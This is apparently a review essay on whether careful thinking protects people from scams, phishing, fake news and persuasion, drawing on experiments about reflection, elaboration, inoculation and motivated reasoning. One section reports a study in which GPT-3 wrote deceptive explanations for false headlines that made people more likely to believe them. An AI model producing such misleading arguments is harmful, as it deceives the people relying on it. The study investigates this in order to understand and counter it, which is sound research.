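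More time also helps less when an email's appearance is misleading. On average, participants in the email experiment mistook three of the phishing emails for genuine ones. These imitated FedEx, Amazon and PayPal, with the right logos and tidy formatting. Participants also mistook two genuine emails for phishing, apparently because the layout looked amateurish. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in computer security, cites ten studies in which reflectiveness or deeper processing helped people tell phishing from genuine messages, but also two in which people who made the effort still fell for complex or well-targeted phishing.

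### Reflection or knowledge?

People who do well on the CRT tend to be better at detecting fraud. The correlation was 0.26 among the 112 people with usable CRT scores in Jones and colleagues' study, and 0.18 in Kelley and colleagues' representative British sample. Pooling that sample with two others gave 0.23. CRT scores therefore account for 3% to 7% of the variation in how well people detect fraud. Numerical skill may explain some of the link, but neither team measured it.

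In the website experiment, high scorers' advantage was about the same with and without time pressure, which is another reason to doubt that they do better because they use the available time to check. With 202 participants the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that reflective people are also better at judging a website at first glance. Sultan and colleagues likewise found that the advantage in judging headlines was about the same with and without time pressure.

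Knowledge matters more than reflection in these data. In the representative sample, people's ratings of their own internet knowledge correlated with detection at 0.40. After Kelley and colleagues accounted for knowledge, age and sex, Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) scores explained only about 2% more of the variation in detection.

They then repeated the study with 288 people who worked in information technology. This group detected fakes better, with an average score of 3.58 against 2.70 in the representative sample, and the correlation with the CRT fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Kelley and colleagues take this to mean that experts recognise fake sites by intuition and don't need to reflect. But in a second sample of 297 IT workers, higher CRT scores went with better detection about as strongly as among other people, so it isn't clear that expertise makes reflection irrelevant.

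None of this shows that getting people to think more would help them. Kelley and colleagues tried to test that by telling some of 288 participants to complete the CRT as quickly as possible and others as accurately as possible. Everyone then judged the websites. The accuracy group scored 0.31 points higher on the three-item CRT, and people with higher CRT scores were better at detecting fakes. Combining these two results, the researchers estimated that the instruction had an "indirect effect" of 0.08 points on detection, and they concluded that analytic thinking had improved performance.

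This is weak evidence. The experimenters randomized the instruction but could not randomize CRT scores, so the link between those scores and detection is only a correlation. If the instruction made people check their sums but had no effect on how they looked at websites, the indirect effect would still be positive, because the instruction raises CRT scores and CRT scores correlate with detection anyway. The informative comparison is between the two groups' website scores, but the conclusion does not rest on it. Even taken at face value, the estimate of 0.08 is about an eighth of the difference that time pressure made.

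### Victims who thought hard about the offer

The main evidence on the other side comes from *The psychology of scams* (2009), a report for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer regulator, by University of Exeter psychologists including Stephen Lea, Peter Fischer and Kath Evans. They found that victims reported putting more effort into analysing scams than non-victims did.

The finding comes from two rounds of questionnaires. The first went by post to 300 volunteers on the university's research panel and produced 103 usable returns. For the second, the researchers had 1,000 questionnaires delivered by hand to homes in Taunton and Yeovil, and got 116 back in usable form. People said whether they had responded to a scam in the past two years, then rated statements from 0 to 10. The statements that seem to have measured effort include "I tend to read most scam offers very thoroughly"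 and one about finding it an intellectual challenge to detect whether an offer is real.

Only about a dozen respondents in each round, roughly a tenth, were victims. In the first round, the difference in effort between victims and non-victims just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), although people who had nearly fallen for a scam differed clearly from non-victims. In the second round, victims and near victims as a combined group reported more effort than non-victims. But answers to the four effort statements agreed so poorly (a reliability of 0.37, against the researchers' own minimum of 0.65) that it is hard to know what they measured.

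Victims also agreed more with almost everything else on the list, for example that a strong authority was behind the offer. Everyone was relying on memory, and some victims may have preferred to remember themselves as careful.

The researchers suggest that the effort results from engaging with the scam. Victims get drawn in and then have something to think about, while many non-victims throw the letter away after a glance and have no effort to report. On this reading, we can learn little from the result about whether effort protects anyone.

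They also report that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam. People who played legitimate lotteries seemed more likely to fall for fake ones, and people who knew something about investments seemed more likely to fall for investment scams. This evidence seems to come mostly from interviews, since the questionnaires did not compare the groups on a knowledge scale. Police Professional's *Who fraudsters really target* (2026), a trade magazine's account of a recent review, reports that educated people are more often victims of several kinds of fraud and attributes this to overconfidence. Greater exposure to scams could also explain these patterns. Someone who buys lottery tickets is more likely to open a letter about a lottery, and the magazine adds that scammers pursue people with higher incomes.

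The idea that successful detection can be quick has better support. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who correctly identified fraudulent websites noticed fewer suspicious clues than people who did not. The proposed explanation is that the successful group found one strong clue and stopped looking. This fits De Neys's account of sound intuition. It also makes the time someone spends on a message a poor guide to how well they are handling it, because a long look might mean either that they are checking carefully or that they have missed the decisive clue.

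One man interviewed kept responding to a scam despite his doubts. After receiving notice of a win in a Spanish lottery, he phoned the "agent", who put him on to a "bank manager", who told him he had to pay to release the money. He objected that lottery winnings aren't taxed. The scammer replied that a resident of Spain would not have to pay, which seemed plausible to him because he didn't know Spanish law, and he sent about £780. His sons told him it was a known scam and showed him evidence, and the Spanish Embassy also told him it was a scam. He then made two more payments and lost over £5,000 in total.

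This man did think about the story. He spotted a real problem with it, but accepted the scammer's explanation. When he checked with people outside the scam, he got the right answer and did not act on it. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows that "think carefully" covers several things, and that questioning the scammer is probably the least useful of them.

### Recognising a scam and responding anyway

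Other victims told the Exeter researchers that they had suspected something was wrong but saw the offer as a gamble worth taking, because the prize was so large compared with the fee.

A later experiment suggests this may be common. In *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021) showed 701 Americans a letter saying that they had won $500,000 and should call an "activation number" before their claim expired. Three-quarters said the letter was a scam and only 25% thought it was genuine, yet 43% were willing to call. So at least 18% of the sample were willing to call even though they thought the letter was a scam.

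(There is a catch. Participants rated their willingness to call first and answered the question about whether the letter was genuine later on. For some of them, that question may have been what raised the suspicion.)

The experiment compared two ways of processing risk. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store both the exact details of what they read and its gist, or bottom-line meaning. Someone attending to detail may weigh a $500,000 prize against a small risk and decide to take the risk, while someone attending to gist is more likely to think that no risk is better than some risk and ignore the letter. Nolte and colleagues therefore told half the participants to focus on the letter's exact details and the other half to imagine summing it up for friends or family in a sentence or two.

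The instructions made no clear difference. Average willingness to call was 3.78 out of 7 in the detail group and 3.51 in the gist group, a gap that could easily be chance. The gist group was slightly more likely to say the letter was a scam (78% against 71%), but this difference fell just short of significance. The study had no group without instructions, so both sets of instructions might have helped, or neither.

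Nolte and colleagues found that people who scored higher on "verbatim" processing were more willing to respond to the letter, and those who scored higher on gist processing were less willing. Both scores came from questionnaires about scams in general, so they didn't measure how closely people read the letter. People rated how far they agreed with gist statements, such as that even low risks happen to some people. For the verbatim score, they estimated their own chances of becoming a victim or having been one. People who thought they were likely to be scammed were more willing to call the number, which may only show that they judged their own vulnerability fairly well. When the researchers put all their measures into one analysis, most of these links became too weak to detect. How much people thought they stood to gain was by far the best predictor of willingness to respond.

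### How scammers limit and redirect thinking

Scammers can stop people from thinking, or they can let people think but control what they think about. The obvious way to stop people from thinking is to rush them. Every bogus lottery letter that the Exeter team examined set a deadline, after which the winnings would supposedly go back to a ministry or into the next draw.

Deadlines don't always make a phishing email more persuasive. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected comments from people who read AI-written phishing emails aimed at them personally. Among comments that leaned one way or the other, 52% of those about urgency were favourable, compared with 76% of those about offers of rewards or favours. One reader thought a 48-hour deadline made the email more realistic, while another wrote that pressure always made them wonder what was wrong.

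Time pressure may be more harmful once someone is already dealing with a scammer. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) surveyed 91 people, 37 of whom had encountered a suspicious job offer. Of those 37, 16 had paid money, and payment coincided almost perfectly with time pressure. But these numbers are tiny, and the pressure may not have caused the payments. Scammers may start pressing only when a target is close to paying, in which case people who dropped out early would never have experienced the pressure.

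A deadline also draws the reader's attention. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a study in which people who paid attention to an email's source and grammar were less likely to fall for phishing, while those who paid attention to the subject line and urgent wording were more likely to. So even a reader who concentrates hard can be focusing on the part the scammer wanted them to see.

Secrecy cuts people off from anyone who might recognise the scam. Some of the lottery letters forbade recipients to tell friends or family, supposedly to stop other people from making a "double claim" on the prize. This reason was false but plausible, since a real organiser might worry about impostors. The Exeter team were struck by how many victims kept quiet without being told to, as though they already knew what a relative would say.

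A large promised prize can make paying a scammer seem worthwhile even to someone who calculates carefully. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a £500,000 prize is real, and claiming it costs £50. The expected winnings are £500, ten times the stake, so by that calculation they should pay. The arithmetic is correct, but the true chance is zero, and more arithmetic won't reveal that. The Office of Fair Trading therefore recommended that campaigns tell the public that nobody ever wins against a scammer, which directly addresses the mistaken estimate of the chance.

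The researchers tried to measure the effect of large rewards by mailing 10,000 simulated prize letters. The letters varied in the size of the prize, how official they looked, and how strongly they were designed to excite the reader. Among people who knew from the start that it was research, a bigger prize raised the stated intention to respond from 1.06 to 1.35 on a 0-to-10 scale, mostly among those who had responded to scams before. Among people who opened the fake letter before learning it was research, the size of the prize had no clear effect. Large sums may therefore matter less than victims' accounts suggest, or a questionnaire may be a poor measure of temptation.

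Scams that start with a small commitment work differently, because each step can be reasonable on its own. One interviewee had spent about £10 on a premium-rate call to find out what he had won. It was a cheap MP3 player, and he would have to pay around £2.50 more for delivery. The £10 was already gone, so his decision should have depended only on whether the player was worth £2.50, which it probably was. The researchers concede that his decision could be called rational, though they think he was more likely chasing his losses. Someone who thinks carefully about each payment separately may never ask whether to deal with the scammers at all.

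In longer frauds, the scammer promises to recover the money already lost, so earlier payments become a reason to make later ones. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, a paper on phone and message scams, describes callers who also use repetition, interruption and threats to induce panic, leaving the victim few opportunities to pause or verify anything. None of the laboratory tasks includes tactics like these.

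### Warnings, delays and fraud education

Britain's "Take Five" and "Stop! Think Fraud" campaigns tell people to pause before they act. Jones and colleagues say their results offer some support for Take Five, but stress that time pressure may be only a small part of the problem. Police Professional goes further, saying the advice to stop, think and check has "a direct evidence base". That seems too strong, because none of the time-pressure experiments tested whether a slogan slows anyone down during a call from someone claiming to be the police.

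Of the studies here, Nolte and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a trial of such advice, and it found no effect. They suggest that a sentence or two of instruction may have been too little, since the programmes that inspired their gist condition took several hours.

Teaching people what to look for seems more promising, though the evidence is indirect. In the last of Kelley and colleagues' studies, 608 people read 15 tips for spotting fake websites, such as checking the domain name for odd letters and never paying by bank transfer. Later they listed as many tips as they could remember and then judged the websites. People who remembered more tips detected fakes better, even after the researchers accounted for working memory and internet knowledge. The average score was 3.72, a full point above the representative sample and slightly above the IT workers. But everyone in the study read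 the tips, and these participants were younger than the representative sample, so the comparison can't show how much the tips helped.

The Exeter team pointed out a weakness in this kind of education. Once people learn to recognise one type of scam, a scammer who invents a new type will do unusually well. The team still thought the best approach might be to teach people to recognise scams at a glance, since that is apparently how most non-victims deal with them. They also suggested that people who receive an unsolicited offer should ask how much they could lose, because other research had found that thinking about losses makes people less inclined to look only for reasons to say yes. This advice about what to think about seems more useful than advice to think longer.

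None of these experiments tested an enforced delay, such as a bank holding a large payment overnight. A delay might well work, but not necessarily because the victim thinks more carefully. Panic fades overnight, and the victim might mention the payment to someone. The man in the Spanish lottery scam kept paying even though he had days to think between payments.

The wider literature does not yet fill these gaps. Hanoch, Wood and colleagues (2026) review fraud research in *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* and write that work is "just emerging" on who is susceptible, how scammers lure people and which educational programmes reduce compliance. That is a thin basis for advising the public on a crime that, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, costs the world an estimated $5 trillion a year.

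### Why laboratory scores overstate protection

Participants in the email and website experiments knew they were looking for fraud, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate accuracy. At home, people open an email to find out what it says, and most never wonder whether it is genuine. Many people probably fail at this step, and an experiment in which participants are asked to judge every message doesn't test it.

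The other problem is that half of the emails in the experiment were phishing. The average participant caught about 12 of the 18 phishing emails and wrongly flagged between five and six of the 18 genuine ones, or 31%. If the same person had an inbox of 1,000 emails, of which only 10 were phishing, they would catch about seven of the 10 at the same rates and wrongly flag roughly 300 genuine emails. That many false alarms would be unworkable, so they would have to become much less suspicious, and they would then miss more of the phishing.

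We can estimate how much more, using the measures from signal detection theory. Suppose the reader is willing to flag wrongly only 1% of genuine emails, and can tell the two kinds apart exactly as well as the unhurried participants could (d′ = 1.19). Then

z(hits) = d′ + z(false alarms) = 1.19 − 2.33 = −1.14

which corresponds to catching 13% of phishing emails. For the hurried group, with a d′ of 1.00, the figure is 9%. The same ability that catches two-thirds of the phishing in the laboratory catches about one in eight in this invented inbox, and having time to think adds four percentage points.

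This is only an illustration. Judging emails is easier in some ways in real life, because people know which bank they use and whether they are expecting a parcel, and they can phone the company. The participants had to treat every email as relevant to them. On the other hand, a laboratory participant isn't frightened and can lose a prize at most.

Researchers have found it hard to get around these problems ethically. The Exeter team sent out 10,000 mailings and packed half of them so that people would see the simulated scam before the letter explaining the research. Of those 5,000 recipients, 525 returned a usable questionnaire. They had read the explanation by then, so even they were reporting how they remembered feeling about a letter they now knew was fake. In a commentary on the review by Hanoch and colleagues, Jacob Stanley and David Smith argue that researchers need to study scams in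 real time because people's vulnerability changes during an encounter.

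## When thinking about a message makes it more persuasive

In most of the experiments on headlines and scams, extra thinking helped people slightly or made no clear difference. Research on persuasion suggests that it can also do harm. People who think about a message pay more attention to its arguments. This protects them when the arguments are obviously weak, but they might be safer paying less attention to weak arguments that look good.

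### Two routes to persuasion

The standard account is *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), by the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. They use "elaboration" to mean relating a message's arguments to what one already knows about the subject. Someone who hears the US Treasury secretary propose a tax reform might work out their own tax bill under the new rules, or might just trust the secretary. Petty and Cacioppo call the first the central route to persuasion and the second the peripheral route, in which people rely on cues such as the speaker's status or the number of arguments.

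Most real cases fall somewhere between the two. How much people think about a message depends on whether they want to (for example, because the issue affects them) and whether they can, which takes attention and some knowledge of the topic. The more they think about it, the more the arguments matter and the less the cues do.

Elaboration means thinking hard about the substance of a message, so not all mental effort counts. An unprepared student who reasons that the answer is probably "b", because "c" has already come up twice, is thinking hard about the pattern of answers rather than the question. Similarly, someone who studies the logo on a phishing email is putting effort into something other than its message.

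*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the theory on 145 University of Missouri students. They heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The researchers told half of them that the change might come the following year, which gave them a reason to think about it, and the other half that it might come in ten years. Half believed that the recording was based on a report by a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it was based on a report by a high-school class. Finally, half heard strong arguments, backed by statistics, and half heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

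The table shows each group's average attitude to the exam in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

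Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the supposed source made a difference of only 0.1. Among students who would not have to sit it, argument strength made a difference of 0.3 and the source 0.7.

So a personal stake protected students from weak arguments with an impressive name attached. But it also made the strong arguments more persuasive, raising the average attitude of students who heard them from 0.14 to about 0.6. Only two of the eight groups differed clearly from the students who had heard no recording. Both had heard strong arguments and had a personal stake, which gave them more reason to think about the message.

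Petty and Cacioppo add that attitudes formed by the central route last longer and stand up better to later counter-arguments. That is good if the attitude is well founded, but someone who has reasoned their way to a false belief may be harder to talk out of it than someone who took it on trust.

### Distraction can help or hurt the persuader

Another way to test the theory is to distract people so they think less about the message. Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby did this in experiments published in 1964, in which American college students heard a speech attacking fraternities. Some watched a film of the speaker, while others heard the speech as they watched an unrelated comic film about a painter. Fraternity members who watched the comedy ended up less favourable to fraternities than those who watched the speaker, though the effect was clearer in some experiments than in others. The choice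 of film made little difference to students who weren't in a fraternity. Festinger and Maccoby proposed that members normally argue back in their heads as they listen, and that the comedy kept them from doing so.

Petty, Wells and Brock showed in 1976 that whether distraction helps the persuader depends on the arguments. Students listened to a message about tuition fees while recording where an X appeared on a screen. In the most distracting condition, it appeared 20 times a minute. The message had a weak version, with arguments that were easy to rebut, and a strong version, with arguments that were hard to rebut. As distraction increased, the weak version became more persuasive and the strong version less so. Distracted students also listed fewer objections to the weak version and fewer favourable thoughts about the strong one.

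According to a rival theory, people value a message more when they have to struggle to hear it. If that were true, distraction should have made both versions more persuasive.

These results may explain a pattern in the experiments on false news. Time limits and memory tasks either made people worse at judging headlines or had no clear effect. A headline makes a claim without arguing for it, so people who think about it have no supporting arguments to be persuaded by. Bago and colleagues tested texts that raised doubts about official accounts. Those texts did offer something like arguments, and deliberation had no detectable benefit.

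### What arguing back requires

People can resist a message by ignoring it, dismissing its source, or counter-arguing, which means thinking of reasons why the message is wrong. Counter-arguing is the form that most clearly depends on deliberation. It takes motivation, which the fraternity members had and the other students lacked, and attention, which the comedy used up. It also takes enough knowledge of the subject to find an objection and judge any reply. The man in the Spanish lottery scam had the motivation and the time, but he didn't know enough about Spanish law to reject the scammer's explanation.

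*The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, a 1976 University of British Columbia thesis, provides some indirect evidence on knowledge. It tested an attack on a cultural truism, a belief so widely accepted that most people have never heard anyone challenge it. Distraction did not make the attack more persuasive. That makes sense if distraction works by interrupting counter-arguments, because people would have had few to interrupt. The thesis recommends a further test with a more disputable belief.

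Counter-arguing can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. The fraternity members were defending their own side, and people can use the same skill to reject good evidence, as in motivated reasoning.

### What makes an argument look strong

Petty and Cacioppo define a strong argument as one that prompts mostly favourable thoughts when people are told to think about it. Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, objected that this makes part of their theory true by definition. If strong arguments failed to persuade people who were thinking carefully, researchers could conclude that the arguments hadn't been strong.

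A Dutch study, *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002), checked 18 arguments from the American experiments against an independent standard. Two judges asked a list of critical questions about each argument, such as whether the evidence had another plausible explanation. The answers counted against the strong arguments 3% of the time and the weak ones 25% of the time, so the strong arguments were better by this standard.

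But the strong arguments also promised more attractive results. One strong argument said the exam led to higher starting salaries, and one weak argument said it made students more anxious. An earlier experiment by Areni and Lutz found that people noticed the difference in attractiveness but not the difference in how well the evidence supported the claims.

The Dutch researchers therefore ran an experiment that kept the promised benefits the same and varied only the quality of the evidence. They gave 60 students at the University of Nijmegen a text in favour of a final oral exam. In the flawed version, a university's grades had risen after it introduced the exam, but it had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. Its evidence for higher salaries came from a single hotel and catering school.

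The flaws made no detectable difference to students' attitudes, even among those who read that their own university would introduce the exam the following year. With only 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the students also wrote down 302 positive or negative thoughts about the text, and only two mentioned the flaws. The small sample explains this less easily, although nobody had asked the students to look for mistakes.

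People who think about a proposal seem to consider mostly whether they would like the result, and much less whether the evidence shows they would get it. This would help anyone selling a fake investment, since they can promise whatever result the target would like.

### False explanations written by a language model

Language models can produce many plausible arguments for false claims. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studies how such arguments affect people. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only a label calling the headline true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Some of the feedback was honest.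 In the rest, the label was wrong and any explanation argued for the wrong answer.

(The preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), gives a total of 1,192 participants because it also includes people who judged trivia statements.)

According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the headline was true because the organisation was launching a national bus tour to publicise its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign.

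Wrong labels alone had a large effect, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This comparison was not preregistered, and the rating scale may account for part of the difference. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. Comparing labels with and without explanations avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence that the explanations themselves persuaded people.

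People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were not clearly less affected by deceptive feedback, with or without an explanation. The analysis was exploratory and the test had only three questions, so this doesn't show that reflection is useless. Still, the result contrasts with the experiments in which more reflective people were better at judging headlines unaided. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may have deferred to the system because it looked like a fact-checker, or that the explanations may have contained new facts that people couldn't assess.

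People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points). The researchers suggest this is due to overconfidence. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, so believing it may have made them feel better informed.

The most encouraging result is that logically invalid explanations led to belief ratings for false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. An explanation is valid if the conclusion would follow from its claims, even if those claims are false. The bus tour explanation is invalid because, even if the tour were real, that wouldn't show that anyone had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". For true headlines, validity made no clear difference.

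Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could help. The evidence is limited because each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the headlines with invalid explanations may have been less believable to begin with than those with valid ones. A stronger test would give different people valid and invalid explanations for the same headline, much as the Dutch researchers did with the oral exam. In that experiment, people mostly overlooked the flaws.

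### Checking a story online

Media literacy courses commonly tell people to look up claims they lack the knowledge to judge. But *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports five experiments in which searching online to check false articles made people more likely to believe them.

Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, a summary for the press, says that 3,006 people rated the accuracy of recent news stories. Those encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. If 30% of people would believe a false story without searching, for example, about 36% would after being encouraged to search.

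Low-quality search results probably explain this effect. Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record people's online activity and found that the effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned lower-quality information. They warn about "data voids", topics on which the available information comes mainly from unreliable sources that support the false claim. A new false story is likely to create one because reputable outlets may not have covered it yet, so a search for its distinctive phrases mostly finds other sites repeating it.

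The experimenters did not decide who got which results, so people who got poor ones may have differed in other ways, such as how they worded their searches.

Searching also consistently raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, while the results for true stories from mainstream sources were mixed. So searching seems to have made people more likely to believe stories from low-quality sources, whether or not the stories were true.

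A small calculation shows how a sensible person could go wrong. Suppose a reader gives a story a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks that a site is twice as likely to report it if it is true. Three sites that report it independently would multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8:

odds = (1/4) × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%

If all three sites copied the story from one another, they should count as only one report:

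odds = (1/4) × 2 = 1/2, a probability of 33%

The reader who ends up at 67% has done the arithmetic correctly but doesn't know that the sites copied the story. (Even 33% is too high if the original site would publish the story whether or not it was true.)

Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching online, and their credibility ratings fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on the researchers' index. The same people rated the same material twice, so the searches may not have caused the whole drop. There is also a lot of reliable information online about COVID-19, but probably not about a false story that appeared yesterday.

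### Too much thinking or poor thinking?

These results may show only that people think badly, which would not be a reason to think less. The Nijmegen students missed flaws that were in the text, and people who searched online could have checked who was behind the sites they found. Petty and Cacioppo would partly agree. They compare someone on the central route to a student who has studied for an exam, who is more likely to be right than one who guesses but may still reason illogically.

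This diagnosis seems mostly correct. None of these experiments found that people who knew the relevant facts and could follow the arguments were worse off for thinking longer. In the Missouri experiment, thinking made students more responsive to arguments that were better by an independent standard. If the evidence in those arguments had been genuine, the students with a stake in the exam would have been right to change their minds.

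But even a good reasoner will reach a false conclusion from a valid argument with a false premise, and checking the logic will only make the argument look better. The reader needs the missing fact, which more thinking can't supply.

The diagnosis is also little practical help to someone told to stop and think, because they will do more of the thinking they are already capable of and may not be able to tell whether it is any good.

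### Warning people in advance

Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of a misleading argument so that they can resist the full version later. William McGuire developed the method in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination. He worked with cultural truisms, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire (1961) reasoned that people are especially likely to have avoided challenges to such beliefs, and so would have had little practice in defending them.

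An experiment by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, also from 1961, compared two ways of preparing people for an attack on truisms they believed. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged about 12.6 without an attack and about 6.6 after an attack without preparation. Reading arguments for the truism beforehand raised the average after an attack only to 7.4, but reading arguments against the truism together with refutations raised it to 10.3. McGuire predicted that supporting arguments, though ineffective alone, would add protection when combined with refutations.

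The refutations gave people counter-arguments, or at least showed them that the belief needed defending. The thesis from British Columbia also concluded that counter-arguing is an important part of how inoculation works.

These experiments measured only whether people kept a belief they already held, and the same method could presumably protect a false one. More recent versions warn people about manipulation techniques instead. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as emotionally manipulative language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. A typical video warns viewers about a technique, explains why it is misleading and gives a harmless example. Viewers became better at distinguishing social media posts that used these techniques from neutral ones. When the researchers ran the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers were about five percentage points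 more likely to recognise a technique in a test question.

Other training may mainly make people more suspicious, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found when they applied signal detection theory to online games such as *Bad News*, which teach people to recognise misinformation. Players showed little or no improvement in telling true news from false.

A later meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments, led by Almog Simchon, also used signal detection theory but found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Some of its authors had developed and tested these interventions, which is a reason for some caution. But it is the broader analysis, so inoculation probably improves discrimination somewhat, though particular games may mostly increase suspicion.

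Training people to recognise techniques such as emotional language and scapegoating also may not help them spot a false explanation that is calm, logically valid and has no scapegoat.

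## Motivated reasoning and rationalisation in people

The arguments in the persuasion experiments came from someone else, but people also come up with their own. In motivated reasoning, they argue towards a conclusion they would like to be true. In rationalisation, they justify a decision with reasons that did not produce it. In both cases, more thinking could make someone more committed to a mistake, and a manipulator who tells people what they want to hear could leave them to do some of the persuading themselves.

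### People need reasons for what they want to believe

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, gives the standard account of motivated reasoning. It distinguishes two goals that people bring to a question: an accuracy goal, which is to find the right answer, whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer. Both goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses.

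On this account, people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias enters when they search their memory for material. Students who want to do well at university may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits academic work. The conclusion feels objective because they don't notice that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different conclusion.

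*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by Kunda that illustrates both the bias and its limits. Women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They rated the research more negatively than men did, or women who drank little coffee. But they still accepted enough of it to raise their estimates of their own risk substantially.

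If Kunda is right, people need a reason to believe a false claim, even one they want to be true. Someone who would love to have won a lottery still needs a reason to think so, which a scammer can provide with an official-looking letter and a patient "bank manager" on the phone. Motivated reasoning should therefore be most dangerous when the manipulator supplies both the temptation and the justification.

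Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people had a reason to be accurate, usually because they expected to justify their judgements to others. These people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, while time pressure made such biases worse. In work by Philip Tetlock, telling people that they would have to justify themselves reduced bias if they learnt this before they saw the evidence, but made no difference to their judgements if they learnt it afterwards. A prompt to think carefully may also be ineffective if people see it after they have read the message.

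Trying harder to be accurate doesn't always help either. In another experiment by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant details about that person. They seem to have thought a careful judge should use all the information available. Kunda concludes that trying to be accurate helps only when people have a better way of reasoning at hand and recognise it as better.

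### Why skill might make the bias worse

If people believe what they want only as far as they can find reasons, those who are good at finding reasons should be able to get away with more. Dan Kahan's claim about partisans is a version of this. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that one person's opinion on gun control or climate change has no effect on crime or the climate, but that disagreeing with friends and colleagues can cost that person their trust. On such questions it makes sense, for the individual, to use intelligence to stay in step with one's group. (This part of the argument doesn't extend to scams, where the victim pays for the mistake.)

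To test the claim, they needed a problem that was hard enough for skill to matter. They chose a table of results from an invented study of whether banning concealed handguns affects crime. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, work through one version:

| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
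| Without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the counts and had to work out the last column for themselves. There are two tempting shortcuts. One is to look only at the cities with a ban, where crime rose in far more places than it fell. The other is to look only at the column for rising crime, where 223 is much bigger than 107. Both suggest that the ban increased crime. The right method compares shares:

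with a ban: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 ≈ 75%

without a ban: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 ≈ 84%

Crime rose in most cities with a ban and in most cities without one, but the proportion was lower among those with a ban, so the invented study supports gun control. Swapping the column headings makes the same numbers support the opposite conclusion, and the shortcuts then wrongly favour gun control.

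Suppose a conservative and a liberal read the version above. Both first think that the ban increased crime. The conservative has no reason to look further, because this answer suits his politics, but the liberal looks again and, if good enough with numbers, finds the right answer. When the headings are swapped, the conservative looks again instead. Kahan and colleagues therefore predicted that numerical skill would help people mainly when the right answer suited their politics, and so would widen the gap between the two sides.

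### The original experiment

Each of the 1,111 American adults in the study saw one of four tables. Two were about the gun ban and two were about a skin cream that might make a rash better or worse, and all four used the same numbers. Participants also took a nine-question numeracy test. It included the three questions from the original Cognitive Reflection Test, so it measured some mixture of skill with numbers and willingness to check a first answer.

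Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. Even in the skin-cream version, only 48% of those in the top half for numeracy got it right, though 75% of those in roughly the top tenth did. In the gun versions, only 57% of that top tenth got it right.

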